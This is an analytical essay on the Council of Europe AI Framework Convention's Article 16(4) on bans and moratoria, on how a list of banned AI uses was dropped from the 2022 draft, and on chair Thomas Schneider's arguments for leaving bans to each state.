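# Thomas Schneider on red lines, bans and moratoria in the Council of Europe AI convention

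## The AI convention and what Article 16(4) requires

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, whose full title also names human rights, democracy and the rule of law, is an international treaty that covers the use of AI by governments and, more loosely, by companies. The Council's Committee of Ministers adopted it on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Article 16(4) obliges each state that joins to assess for itself whether certain uses of AI call for a ban, a moratorium or some other measure. The convention itself contains no red lines, meaning uses that a legal text forbids outright rather than leaving them to case-by-case decisions. Its articles don't mention live facial recognition or social scoring (rating people on their behaviour or traits and treating them better or worse accordingly).

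Thomas Schneider, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the negotiations, put forward a first draft in 2022 that listed banned practices. He later defended a general text that lets states choose the means. How much was lost in this change depends on what Article 16(4) requires, which is easy to overstate.

### The negotiators and the signatories

The Council of Europe is a separate organisation from the European Union. It dates from 1949 and has 46 member states, including all 27 EU members. All 46 have accepted the European Convention on Human Rights, which the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg enforces. The Council set up a Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) for the AI treaty. Schneider, an ambassador from Switzerland's Federal Office of Communications, became its chair in April 2022.

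The CAI's membership extended beyond Europe. The explanatory report, the convention's official commentary, lists eleven observer states that took part in the drafting: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Argentina, Peru, Uruguay, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See (Council of Europe, 2024). The European Commission negotiated for the EU, and 68 representatives of civil society and industry attended as observers.

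A state that signs the convention becomes a Party only when it ratifies it (or gives an equivalent formal consent), and so far very few have. By the Council of Europe's (2026) count, Albania's signature on 15 June 2026 brought the number of signatories to 21: 15 member states, five non-members (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay) and the EU. Some authors give higher figures because they count the EU's 27 members individually. Switzerland signed on 27 March 2025.

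The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). In late October 2026, the entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, still listed no other ratification. Article 30 requires five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states, and the convention then enters into force at the start of the first month after a three-month wait. On those figures, it is not in force and cannot be before February 2027. So far, therefore, only the EU has accepted the duties described below.

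### The words of the clause

Under the convention (Council of Europe, 2024, treaty series no. 225), a Party "shall assess the need for a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" for "certain uses" of AI systems "where it considers such uses incompatible" with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

"Shall assess" is firmer wording than some other articles use. Article 13 merely calls on Parties to enable supervised test environments, and under Article 15(2) they need only "seek to ensure" that people know when they are dealing with a machine. Article 16(4) makes only an assessment compulsory, however. It sets no deadline or method, and a Party need not publish the result.

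The possible outcomes range from severe to very mild. A ban forbids a use with no set end, while a moratorium suspends it for a time or until certain conditions are met. "Other appropriate measures" could cover almost anything, because Article 1(2) allows legislative, administrative "or other" measures throughout the convention. The drafters accept non-binding guidance, internal circulars and industry agreements on self-regulation in their commentary on that article. A government can therefore judge a use incompatible with human rights and still respond with a measure far short of a ban.

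"Certain uses" refers to what people do with a system rather than to the technology itself. The same face-matching software could remain legal for unlocking a phone and become illegal on a camera above a protest march. The convention does not list these uses. The closest it comes is a passage in the preamble in which the signatories oppose the repressive use of AI, including "arbitrary or unlawful surveillance and censorship practices". A preamble creates no duty of its own, and this passage covers surveillance only if it is already arbitrary or unlawful.

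The most important words in Article 16(4) are "where it considers", in which "it" means the Party. Read literally, they require an assessment only once a government already considers some use of AI incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Article 16(1) requires every Party to have measures for identifying and assessing the risks of AI systems, so a government can't simply refuse to look, but it can still conclude that no use is incompatible.

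### The drafters' commentary

Two paragraphs of the explanatory report deal with the clause. According to its opening lines, the report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, though it may help in reading it. This caveat makes little difference to the question of who decides, since the report and the treaty text agree on that point.

Under paragraph 111, each Party decides which uses are "incompatible" and then decides separately whether such a use needs a ban or moratorium or whether another measure is enough. No other Party or organ of the Council of Europe has a say in either decision.

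In paragraph 112, the drafters write that because bans and moratoria are grave steps, a Party should consider them only where it finds that a particular use poses an "unacceptable risk" to human rights, democracy or the rule of law. They suggest that the Party might also examine carefully whether any available measure could mitigate the risk. The wording ("may include, for example") encourages Parties to consider mitigation first but does not require it. A ban should also come with a review procedure, so that the Party can update or lift it, for instance once the risk has fallen enough or adequate safeguards exist. Review can also lead to tighter rules, since the drafters give the discovery of new unacceptable practices as another reason for an update. They also note the importance of public consultation, on which Article 19 contains a general duty, qualified by "seek to ensure" and "as appropriate".

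The guidance helps a government judge when a ban would be excessive, but not when the lack of a ban would leave too little protection. However, nothing in the convention prevents a government from going further, since Article 22 preserves every Party's freedom to grant wider protection.

### What a Party could breach

If a Party's police use live facial recognition at demonstrations and the government concludes that this is incompatible with freedom of assembly, Article 16(4) requires it to assess whether to ban the practice, suspend it or deal with it in some other way. The government breaches the paragraph if it skips that assessment, but it can comply by carrying it out and settling on stricter authorisation rules. Had it judged the practice compatible, the paragraph would not have applied. A Party can follow this process for every use of AI in the country, ban none of them and still comply.

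A sham assessment would be easier to attack, because states have to perform their treaties in good faith, but a critic would first need to see the assessment. A government could also find a use incompatible, assess the options properly and then do nothing. The wording of Article 16(4) seems to allow this. Article 16(3) probably doesn't, since it requires measures that seek to ensure that harmful impacts "are adequately addressed", and in paragraph 111 the drafters warn of excessive risks if such uses go unregulated. Even then, a measure milder than a ban could bring the Party back into compliance.

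Vladislava Stoyanova (2025), a legal scholar at Lund University, reaches the same conclusion in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. She finds no obligation to ban any system, only a "procedural obligation" to assess the need for a ban. (She cites the paragraph as 16(3), but it is 16(4).) Marc Rotenberg (2025), who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy network, and took part in the drafting, reads the convention more broadly. *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* states that the convention "recognizes the need to prohibit certain AI systems". The convention recognises only a need to assess whether prohibition is necessary, and Rotenberg summarises the Parties' duties in those narrower terms a few paragraphs later.

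Article 16(4) allows a Party to ban nothing, but the treaty as a whole may not. The best argument that it could require a ban rests on Article 4, under which each Party must adopt or maintain measures to ensure that AI activities are consistent with its human rights obligations under international and domestic law. Unlike Article 16(4), Article 4 does not include the words "it considers". The explanatory report calls this an obligation of result, meaning that the state may choose its means provided that the outcome conforms to the law. If some use of AI violated human rights in every form it could take, a Party that tolerated it would breach Article 4 whatever it had concluded under Article 16(4), and a ban might be the only way to comply. A member state could also lose a case over the same use in Strasbourg, under the European Convention on Human Rights.

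This would rarely matter if Stoyanova is right about Article 4. The drafters expressly meant to create no new human rights obligations, so the article's force comes entirely from existing law, which has little that is specific to AI. She also finds the phrase "obligation of result" confusing, because harm and the risk of harm occur constantly and courts do not find a violation on that basis alone. They ask what the state knew, whether its conduct or inaction caused the harm, and what it could reasonably have done. Many intrusions on rights such as privacy are lawful if they have a legal basis and are necessary and proportionate. Few uses of AI will fail such tests in every setting, and a court usually gives the answer after the event, about one set of facts, whereas a red line is meant to settle the question in advance.

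Her criticism of the vocabulary bears on the same point. Article 16 refers to "risks", to "adverse impacts" and, in the paragraph on bans, to uses "incompatible with the respect for" human rights, without explaining how these terms relate. If "incompatible" means a violation, the use is already illegal and the Party must stop it. If it covers serious risks short of a violation, Article 16(4) adds only a duty to consider a ban.

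Stoyanova argues that the convention's lack of risk categories need not make its obligations weaker than those of the EU AI Act, because the Act offers so many ways out of its "high-risk" category. This is a fair argument about high-risk systems, but it doesn't extend to prohibited uses, which the Act lists in advance, while Article 16(4) leaves each government to decide what to ban.

### Uses beyond the clause's reach

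Article 3 narrows the clause further. The convention applies in full to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, such as a contractor that screens benefit claims for a ministry. For all other private actors, each Party can either apply the principles and obligations of Chapters II to VI, which include Article 16(4), or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks. The drafters accept voluntary measures under the second option. A Party that chooses the second option has no duty under Article 16(4) to consider a ban on, say, a private company's scoring of its customers.

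Each Party has to declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change it later. Overheid.nl shows three such declarations. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors, and the EU will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures.

Under a separate exemption, a Party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, whoever carries them out, although those activities must still respect international law and the Party's democratic institutions. The convention still covers ordinary police work when national security is not at stake, and dual-use systems when they serve other purposes. This boundary is awkward for biometric surveillance (the use of faces, voices, gait or other bodily traits to identify, track or classify people), because the same camera network may fall under Article 16(4) when detectives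 use it to find a thief and escape it when an intelligence service uses it to follow a suspected spy. In practice, the government that runs the cameras is the first to decide which case applies.

The convention excludes national defence, in wording the drafters took from the Council of Europe's founding statute, so no Party has to assess autonomous weapons. The exemption for research and development matters less here because it covers only systems not yet available for use. It also does not apply when testing could interfere with human rights, as a live police trial on a public street might.

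### What reporting could reveal

Article 26 requires each Party to have at least one independent national mechanism, with adequate powers and resources, to oversee compliance. No international court or inspectorate will check the assessments. The convention creates a Conference of the Parties, made up of the Parties' own representatives, which can discuss problems, hold public hearings and recommend interpretations, but none of this is binding. If two Parties disagree about what the convention means, Article 29 requires them to seek a settlement through negotiation or another peaceful means of their choice. The Conference could also propose an amendment that adds a list of banned uses, but an amendment takes effect only once every Party has accepted it.

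Reporting is therefore the most likely source of evidence. Article 24 requires each Party to report within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done to apply the convention to public authorities and to address the risks from private actors. Assessments under Article 16(4) fall within that subject, but Article 24 does not mention them specifically. How useful the reports are will depend largely on their format, which the Conference is to decide. If each Party had to state which uses it had considered incompatible, what options it had weighed and why it had chosen one of them, outsiders could compare governments and see which had nothing to report. With a vaguer format, they could not distinguish a government that studied live facial recognition for a year and decided against a ban from one that never considered the question. Based on the ratification figures of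 October 2026, the first reports will not be due before 2029.

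## How the list of banned uses left the draft, 2021 to 2024

Schneider's first proposal, the zero draft of 30 June 2022, contained a list of banned AI uses. The list was absent from his revised draft of 6 January 2023 and from every later version. It had already been removed when the closed negotiations began.

### CAHAI's two examples

The idea of naming particular uses came from CAHAI, the preparatory committee that worked from 2019 to 2021. Its recommendations, adopted in December 2021, appear in the Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2022). Paragraph 21 mentions "red lines" but doesn't specify any. CAHAI wanted the treaty to "provide for the possibility" of a full or partial moratorium or ban on systems that pose an unacceptable risk.

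CAHAI then named two kinds of system that "may require particular attention, taking into account possible legitimate exceptions". One was "some" systems that use biometrics to identify or categorise people or to infer their characteristics or emotions, particularly where this leads to mass surveillance. The other was social scoring used to decide who gets essential services. CAHAI treated a ban as a last resort, for cases in which no other "feasible and equally efficient" measure would reduce the risk. It also wanted review procedures so that a government could lift a ban.

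### The three bans in the zero draft

The Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), marked "Proposal by the Chair", dealt with bans in two articles. Article 13 followed CAHAI closely. It required states to "provide for the possibility of imposing a full or partial moratorium or ban" on systems with unacceptable levels of risk, but to consider one only if "there are no other measures available" to mitigate the risk. This test was stricter than CAHAI's, which would have allowed a ban even if a weak or impractical alternative existed.

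Article 14 went well beyond CAHAI. It opened with the words "The following artificial intelligence practices shall be banned" and listed three:

- public authorities' use of AI systems "using biometrics to identify, categorise or infer emotions of individuals";
- social scoring to determine access to essential services, if it leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the person's behaviour;
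- any other use by public authorities for purposes that are incompatible with the "core values of democratic societies", pursue no legitimate aim and are not necessary in a democratic society.

The biometrics ban was very broad. It applied only to public authorities, but it was not limited to live cameras, public places or the police. On its face it covered a detective running a fingerprint through a matching system, and a forensic team using face-matching software to name the victims of a plane crash. The draft had dropped CAHAI's word "some", its reference to mass surveillance and its "legitimate exceptions". Article 8 allowed restrictions for national security and the prevention of crime, but only on procedural rights such as the right to an explanation. Article 26 prohibited reservations, so a state could not join the convention and opt out of the ban.

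The EU was planning a much narrower ban. According to the European Commission's *Recommendation for a Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022), the EU's proposed AI Act would have banned real-time remote biometric identification for law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces, with some exceptions.

The broad reading, in which the item also covers identifying people, is more likely, though the drafters may not have meant to go so far. "Identify" adds almost nothing to "infer" if both refer to emotions, and the phrase comes from CAHAI's paragraph, where the concern was mass surveillance. But "emotions of individuals" can grammatically be the object of all three verbs, and the item would then ban only emotion recognition. ALLAI and the International Commission of Jurists read it that way in their comments on the draft, and the jurists proposed a few extra words to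 cover identifying people.

Only the biometrics ban was a red line in the strict sense, because the other two depended on judgement. Applying the scoring ban would have meant deciding whether a scheme treated people disproportionately. The catch-all at the end required even more judgement, and because "and" joined its three conditions, it would have covered only uses that met all three. A grossly excessive surveillance programme with a legitimate aim would have fallen outside it.

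Article 4 of the restricted draft applied the convention to AI activities "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". Statewatch, the civil liberties group that published the draft, wrongly said in *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the draft proposed rules only for AI systems that the public sector operates. The mistake is understandable, since two of the three bans covered only public authorities, but the ban on social scoring was not limited to them.

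### From a list to an assessment

The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) replaced both articles with a single paragraph, Article 24(3). It required each Party to "provide for the possibility of imposing a moratorium or ban on certain applications" where "the competent domestic authority" considered this appropriate and necessary.

Along with the list, the draft lost the threshold of unacceptable risk, the last-resort test and the review procedure, so governments had more freedom to ban something than under Article 13. The whole text had become more general, and the preamble no longer gave examples of harmful practices, such as unrestricted mass surveillance and unlawful electoral interference.

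Article 5(b) of the revised draft kept one part of Article 14 in another form. It required states to ensure that any interference with human rights from a public authority's use of AI in decision-making was compatible with the core values of democratic societies, in accordance with the law and necessary in pursuit of a legitimate public interest. These conditions were nearly the same as those in the old catch-all, but an interference now had to meet all of them to be acceptable. This made the protection stronger, although it was no longer a ban.

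The wording on bans then became firmer. After the first reading of the revised draft, Schneider and the Secretariat prepared the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated 7 July, which required states to "put in place mechanisms" for a moratorium or ban. A statutory provision letting a minister prohibit a system would probably have satisfied the January text, but a mechanism suggests a working procedure and somebody responsible for it. The July wording was closer to Article 18(2) of the zero draft, which had required "efficient procedures" for imposing bans.

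The Council of Europe's second-reading draft of 18 December 2023 kept the mechanisms. The convention adopted in May 2024 dropped them and instead required Parties to "assess the need" for a ban. The final clause is weaker than the 2023 drafts in that a Party need not have any procedure for banning a use. Whether it is weaker overall than the January 2023 version is less clear. That version required a state to have the legal power to ban a use, but never to consider using it. The final clause doesn't require that power, but a Party must consider whether a ban is needed once it considers a use "incompatible".

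### The closed drafting group

At its meeting of 21 to 23 September 2022, the CAI set up a drafting group open only to potential Parties, which excluded the NGOs and companies with observer status. According to the International Chamber of Commerce, itself an observer, the United States proposed the arrangement and Canada and the United Kingdom supported it (*Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Statewatch quotes the news site Euractiv as reporting that the United States made the proposal to keep countries' positions from becoming public.

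How the CAI took this decision is in dispute. ICC reports that the proposal was not formally approved by consensus, although the minutes presented it as approved. Anonymous sources told Euractiv that the United States had pressured the Secretariat. However, the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2022), dated the last day of the meeting, records that the group was created and that the CAI adopted the list itself. Such a record is good evidence that delegations allowed the decision to pass, though it does little to show that they debated it.

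The CAI returned to the question in January 2023, after AlgorithmWatch, Fair Trials and four other organisations wrote to Schneider asking to join the group or at least observe it. Four member states favoured closer observation. According to ICC, the decision might have been reversed, but the United Kingdom and the EU suggested upholding it and the other countries then agreed. The committee had now explicitly backed the exclusion, whatever had gone wrong in September.

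Schneider defended closed drafting sessions. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023), he affirmed that openness matters to the organisation but argued that involving outsiders in a treaty negotiation does not mean opening every step and discussion to them. He pointed out that civil society, academia and industry had taken an extensive part in CAHAI's work. He also proposed holding a plenary before and after every drafting session and sending all participants the new texts, with the reasons for them, within days, so that observers could suggest changes in writing. Closed sessions let delegates compromise without having to defend each concession in public, and Schneider had opened the meeting by asking for "willingness to make compromises".

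The procedure met part of the objection. Observers would see what had changed and could respond, but they would not necessarily learn which government had asked for the change. Critics were not satisfied. Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023) called the decision startling and inconsistent with the CAI's own terms of reference.

None of this can explain why the list disappeared. The CAI gave Articles 13 and 14 a preliminary reading in September 2022, at a plenary that observers attended. ICC's *Second Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) noted afterwards that the convention might ban AI in certain contexts and that how it would do so was "currently undecided". By 6 January 2023, Schneider and the Secretariat had prepared a text without the list. When the drafting group met the following week, the CAI gave it only the final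 provisions, on matters such as signature and entry into force. For the February session, the CAI assigned the group the preamble and the chapter on follow-up.

The closed group is more likely to have been responsible for the later change from mechanisms to an assessment, which came after two readings of the revised draft. That change is also harder to trace because the group was closed, which the NGOs had complained about.

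### Why the list went

Neither the 2022 list of decisions nor the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2023) contains a decision to delete Article 14. In January the CAI agreed to negotiate on the basis of the revised draft. Delegations had had the draft for five days at most, and Schneider expressed regret about the short notice. They accepted it without prejudice to their views on either version, so any of them could still have asked to restore the list. Schneider put his name to both the draft with the list and the draft without it, but a chair's draft is a starting point for negotiation, so neither is good evidence of what he personally thought about biometric surveillance.

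Schneider explained in general terms at the January meeting that the revised draft reflected comments that delegations and observers had made before and during the September plenary. The Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which Statewatch published, contains written comments from seven member states and Japan but none from the United States or Canada.

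Japan objected most bluntly. It listed every paragraph of Articles 13 and 14 among provisions that "seem to be too ambitious" and doubted that states could implement them. It made the same complaint about many other provisions, including the article on national supervisory authorities, so its objection was not specifically about bans.

Sweden asked why the draft singled out biometrics and social scoring. It had noticed that the draft commentary called them "a few examples of the systems which may require particular attention". That is CAHAI's language, and it is hard to reconcile with "shall be banned". Sweden also asked how the CAI would settle the final list if this one was provisional.

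Malta agreed that social scoring needs regulation, but thought it out of place in an instrument about technology because such bans cover only the use of AI in an activity, not the activity itself. A ban would not affect a welfare office that scored claimants by hand, for example. Switzerland, Schneider's own country, also wanted the convention to regulate AI's harmful effects rather than the technology where possible, and to give states "as much leeway as possible" in designing national mechanisms.

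Others took the opposite view. Türkiye found the draft too high-level and wanted the CAI to use CAHAI's more detailed work, especially on risk levels and bans. The Council of Europe's anti-racism commission welcomed the ban on social scoring, and ALLAI wanted to extend the other two bans to private companies. Microsoft argued that police use of facial recognition could improve public safety under strict legal safeguards. A total ban would rule out that use. The Istanbul Bar Association suggested a limited exception for policing and complained that Articles 13 and 14 seemed to set different rules for the same thing.

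Documents show that several delegations criticized Article 14. Their criticism better explains why Schneider would rewrite the article than why he would drop it. An exception for criminal investigations and a clearer object for the word "identify" would have answered much of the criticism.

The EU's position may explain why the list was removed. In August 2022 the European Commission found "a very significant overlap" between the zero draft and the proposed AI Act, and insisted that the convention be fully consistent with existing and future EU law. The Act's biometrics ban was still under negotiation in Brussels, and Article 14 would have committed the EU to a wider one. At the September plenary, the Commission unexpectedly asked for more time to align the two texts, which effectively barred EU members from negotiating individually (Global Partners Digital, 2022). More than half of the Council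 of Europe's members therefore had little freedom to defend or attack Article 14 at its only reading. The Commission's wish for consistency and its request for delay are documented, but the claim that either led Schneider to remove the list is an inference, though a fairly strong one. The Commission did not ask for the article's deletion in its explanatory memorandum.

The case that non-European states got the list removed is weaker. Japan's objection is documented, and on 30 June 2022, the date on the zero draft, the Committee of Ministers had instructed the CAI to write a convention "focused on general common principles" and open to non-members. A list of specific prohibitions does not fit that instruction well, and Schneider later defended the general text partly by its global reach. But CAHAI had also wanted states outside Europe to join, and it still singled out biometrics and social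 scoring. The documented pressure from the United States concerned the closed drafting group and, later, the private sector, not the bans. CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* describes an American campaign, supported by Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, to keep private companies out of the convention. Such an exemption would have left the biometrics ban intact, because that ban never applied to companies.

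## Schneider's case for leaving bans to each state

Schneider has defended the convention, mainly its generality, in interviews and on conference panels since 2023. He does not mention Article 16(4) in any of the appearances described below, and he rarely discusses bans. His case for leaving them to each state therefore rests on broader arguments about global reach, legal diversity, context and the instruments that can follow. He came closest to the subject of Article 16(4) in an answer about biometric data at borders. According to one news report, he announced a global ban, but the report quotes only two words from him on that point.

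### Reaching the countries that make AI

In early 2024, with the negotiations nearly over, Schneider argued that other countries would not be inclined to sign a convention written only to suit Europe. He said in Swissinfo's *AI regulation* that without the countries that have the largest AI industries, Europe would remain a "closed club". He returned to the point on 19 June 2024 while moderating a panel on the convention at EuroDIG, a yearly European conference on internet policy. According to the machine-generated transcript in EuroDIG's *The Framework Convention on AI and human rights* (2024), he said that most AI systems come from countries outside the EU or even outside Europe.

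This is a serious argument when applied to bans. The AI Act already prohibits certain practices in the 27 EU countries, so a list of bans in the convention would have changed least there. It could have changed more in countries without such a law, but only if they joined. However, 19 Council of Europe members are outside the EU, including the United Kingdom, Türkiye and Switzerland. A list could have bound any of them that ratified, even if the United States never signed, although a stricter text might have deterred some of them too.

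Other negotiators support Schneider's account of the trade-off. Mario Hernández Ramos, the law professor who led Spain's delegation, told the EuroDIG panel that some governments did not want binding international rules before they had detailed national ones. He said accepting very general principles was the only way to keep them on board. David Fairchild, who led Canada's delegation, described his job as keeping the convention applicable to as many states as possible. Mauricio Gibson of the British government warned at the UN's Internet Governance Forum on 15 December 2024 that an overly prescriptive convention would have been hard for many countries to join, according to Digital Watch's *The 1st international treaty on AI and Human Rights* (2024).

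All three were defending a text they had helped to write. Hernández Ramos's account is the strongest evidence because he was describing a concession by his own side, which had wanted stronger protection of fundamental rights. But his example of what it gave up was a specific bill of rights for AI, not a list of bans. None of the three named a government that would have stayed out because of red lines. The threat that did become public, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), was that the United States and several allies would not sign a treaty that covered the private sector.

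Critics also questioned whether anyone had asked Schneider to seek so many signatures. Swissinfo pointed out that the CAI's terms of reference called for "a global view of the subject" and inclusive consultation, but did not require as many signatories as possible. Schneider replied that a global approach was part of his mandate and that the negotiating partners wanted it. The Committee of Ministers' instruction of June 2022 partly supports him, but it left the CAI to decide how much content to give up to gain signatures.

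Participants also disagreed about what kind of convention to write. When the negotiations ended in March 2024, Schneider told the Swiss news agency Keystone-SDA that the will "on all sides" for an agreement with global reach had prevailed, according to The Swiss Times' *Council of Europe committee draws up AI agreement with "global reach"* (2024). By June he was recalling "hard fights" over whether to write a more European convention instead.

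The other objection was that the United States, the country that mattered most, would never be bound. US ratification needs a two-thirds majority in the Senate, and Swissinfo considered it almost impossible. Schneider answered that he did not know whether the United States would sign, but that a signature would send a strong signal and that American involvement in the talks mattered to other countries. The United States did sign, but the global approach has so far produced no binding commitments outside the EU.

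### The dispute over his neutrality

Some participants thought Schneider had gone beyond making the convention attractive to non-European states and was taking their side. Sources familiar with the talks told the news site Euractiv that the chair and the Secretariat "were not neutral throughout the negotiations" and had pushed the arguments of the United States and other observer countries while setting aside opposing ones. Euractiv had already reported in *EU's AI ambitions at risk* (2023) that the Secretariat was indulging an American proposal to apply the convention only to public bodies, with each country free to extend it to companies. The Swiss delegation later also favoured this "opt-in".

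Schneider called the accusation unfair. "All sides accuse me of not giving their position enough attention," he told Swissinfo. He described himself as a moderator and service provider who was not allowed to express his own opinion. He said that when in doubt he would include one more proposed amendment in a document, even if he was sure it could not win a majority.

A neutral chair would expect complaints from every side, but a partial one could hear them too, so this reply does little to show that he was neutral. His practice of including amendments is a better answer, at least for the drafts. But he did have a view on the largest strategic question. He told the EuroDIG panel that he "was convinced, and so was the Secretariat" that a text with global reach was important, and that people had criticised him in the media for being too inviting to non-European countries. A chair can properly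 hold that view if the mandate supports it, but it would still have made the objections of states outside Europe harder to set aside.

Euractiv also suggested a Swiss motive, since a diplomatic success could have helped Alain Berset, a former Swiss interior minister who was a leading candidate for Secretary General of the Council of Europe. Schneider dismissed the idea, saying he had spoken to Berset two or three times in 13 years. The published accusations of bias rest on anonymous sources and do not explain why the list of bans was removed.

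### The "what" and the "how"

Closing the EuroDIG panel in June 2024, Schneider said the convention has obligations "in the what, with quite an option in the how", and that "the what is clear". Earlier in the session, he had said that states share values but implement them differently. Fairchild compared the treaty to a rule that every country must have a cat that catches mice but may choose its colour.

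On this view, the "what" is respect for human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and a ban is only one way to secure it. One state might prohibit police face recognition by statute, while another might require a judge's warrant for each search. If both protected people equally well, there would be no reason to favour the ban in an international treaty. Schneider's remarks at a 2024 event run by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, fit this reading. According to ITU's *AI Governance Day*, he said the drafters wanted to ensure that existing rights apply wherever AI is used, not to create new ones.

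At the Internet Governance Forum in December 2024, Schneider gave another reason for keeping the convention very general, which was that it should last 10 or, hopefully, 20 years. The Global Public Policy Institute, a think tank, likewise reports that the negotiators feared prescriptive rules would quickly become outdated and might reduce the number of signatories (GPPi, 2026). An amendment takes effect only if every Party accepts it, so a badly drawn ban on biometrics could have stayed in the treaty for years after most governments wanted to correct it.

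Wolfgang Benedek of the University of Graz asked the panel what a binding treaty adds if states are free to choose how they implement it and may even rely on companies to regulate themselves. Fairchild answered that "a half loaf is better than no loaf", and that getting a treaty is sometimes more important than getting the language right. Hernández Ramos agreed. This is a reasonable defence of accepting a weak treaty over none, but it does not show that including a short list of bans would have prevented a treaty.

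The larger problem is that Schneider's formula does not fit Article 16(4) well. It better describes other parts of the convention. For example, states must give people an effective way to lodge complaints but can decide how to do so. On bans, each Party also decides which uses are incompatible with human rights, so the convention leaves open the "what" as well as the "how".

In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, another GPPi report, Hoxtell (2025) partly supports the flexible approach. Hoxtell finds that the convention's general, technology-neutral principles make it more robust, but expects the exemptions, including the one for most private-sector activity, to limit its effect.

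### Engines, passports and borders

Schneider's best-known argument compares AI to engines. He told another EuroDIG session on 19 June 2024 that no single law governs engines everywhere and that there is no UN agency for them. Countries have separate rules for cars, aircraft, drivers, roads and factory machines. He made the same comparison at the ITU event, where he said "the function of the engine, the effect of the tool" should be what counts.

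In EuroDIG's *Innovation and ethical implication* (2024), Schneider also used engines to explain why states regulate the same risk differently. Aviation rules are fairly uniform because an aircraft has to be able to land anywhere. Road rules vary far more. The British drive on the left, and some German motorways have no speed limit, which he attributed partly to national identity and partly to the car industry's image. He concluded that complete harmonisation would require harmonising cultures.

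This is a good argument against banning a technology in every setting, as his own 2022 draft came close to doing for public authorities' use of biometrics, but a poor one against banning a particular use. Rules for engines include many prohibitions, and a speed limit outside a school is as specific to its context as a ban on live face recognition at demonstrations would be. Schneider also conceded that AI probably needs more harmonisation than engines did, because AI systems and data are much easier to move and copy. That concession supports having at least some common rules.

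Schneider gave his most direct answer on bans in the same session. A member of the Council of Europe's youth advisory council asked about surveillance technology at borders, which collects biometric data on migrants, and whether states should ban it completely or allow it under human supervision.

Schneider began with the Swiss vote on biometric passports. People had objected less to the biometric data in the passport, he said, than to the plan to store it in a central database. He argued that whether a system is acceptable therefore often depends on how it works and what safeguards it has. Face or emotion recognition might solve a serious problem in medicine, while the same technology used for another purpose "can be a disaster". He wanted a suitable regime for each context. The convention offers very abstract guidance, he added, but states have to work out the concrete answers themselves.

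His medical example shows that a broad ban can rule out beneficial uses. A public hospital that used AI to read a patient's emotions would probably have fallen under the biometrics item in his 2022 draft. The passport example is less helpful, because a traveller who uses a passport machine avoids a queue and can often choose a staffed desk instead, while a migrant under surveillance at a border usually has no such choice. Schneider acknowledged that people may sometimes be forced to use a system they distrust, but he did not say whether any form of border surveillance should be banned.

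Vanja Skoric of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a human rights group, answered that a system that breaches human rights should not be used, and that UN and European human rights officials had called for bans on such uses. Like Schneider, she said that the answer depended on safeguards and on an assessment of how far a system harms rights. But she treated a breach as enough to rule a system out, whereas he went on to look for the right regime for each context.

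In the session on the convention later that morning, an audience member gave a stronger example against a general ban on AI in migration. He had seen migrants in Italy wait about 12 months in detention for a judge to rule on their refugee status. Software that sped up such cases might protect their rights better than a ban would. But a ban limited to biometric surveillance would not cover that software.

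Schneider had not addressed a similar issue when it came up in Kyoto in October 2023. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, singled out facial recognition for mass surveillance as a threat to human rights and democratic values. In IGF's *Shaping AI to ensure Respect for Human Rights and Democracy* (2023), he replied only to her remarks on combining innovation with the protection of rights. He was moderating a crowded panel that was running late, so his silence is weak evidence of his views.

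### The "global ban" of February 2024

On 23 February 2024 the Italian news agency ANSA reported that the Council of Europe was calling for a global ban on AI practices that undermine democracy, "from amplification of disinformation to mass surveillance". According to the article, Schneider said this was the "clear signal" the organisation wanted to send with the convention.

Only the words "clear signal" are Schneider's; ANSA describes the ban, its global scope and the two examples in its own words. He sounds much more cautious elsewhere in ANSA's *AI* (2024), which quotes him at length. He says that exemptions for national security are "sensitive but sometimes necessary", and that delegations were still debating how far the convention could oblige states to regulate companies and what it should leave "to their discretion".

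The text under negotiation contained no such ban, and the draft of December 2023 let states choose which uses to ban. On 11 March 2024, 17 days after the interview, the EU's data protection supervisor expressed concern about the draft's "lack of clear prohibitions", according to the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). Schneider's later remarks also fit the headline poorly. At EuroDIG that June, he asked whether anyone really wanted a treaty that obliged states to regulate the media on questions of truth, and said this would be impossible in Switzerland.

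He most likely described the convention as a signal against certain practices, and ANSA reported this as a call for a ban. He may also have spoken more loosely than the quotations suggest. Either way, the article is weak evidence that he still wanted red lines in the convention in 2024.

### Leaving room for later rules

Schneider presents the convention as a beginning. At EuroDIG in 2024 he said that countries were only starting to develop rules for AI, "but at least we have started". In December he called the convention a baseline that more specific binding and non-binding rules would have to complement. His main example was HUDERIA, the CAI's method for assessing the effects of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The committee had just adopted 20 pages of guidance, and more detailed questionnaires would follow.

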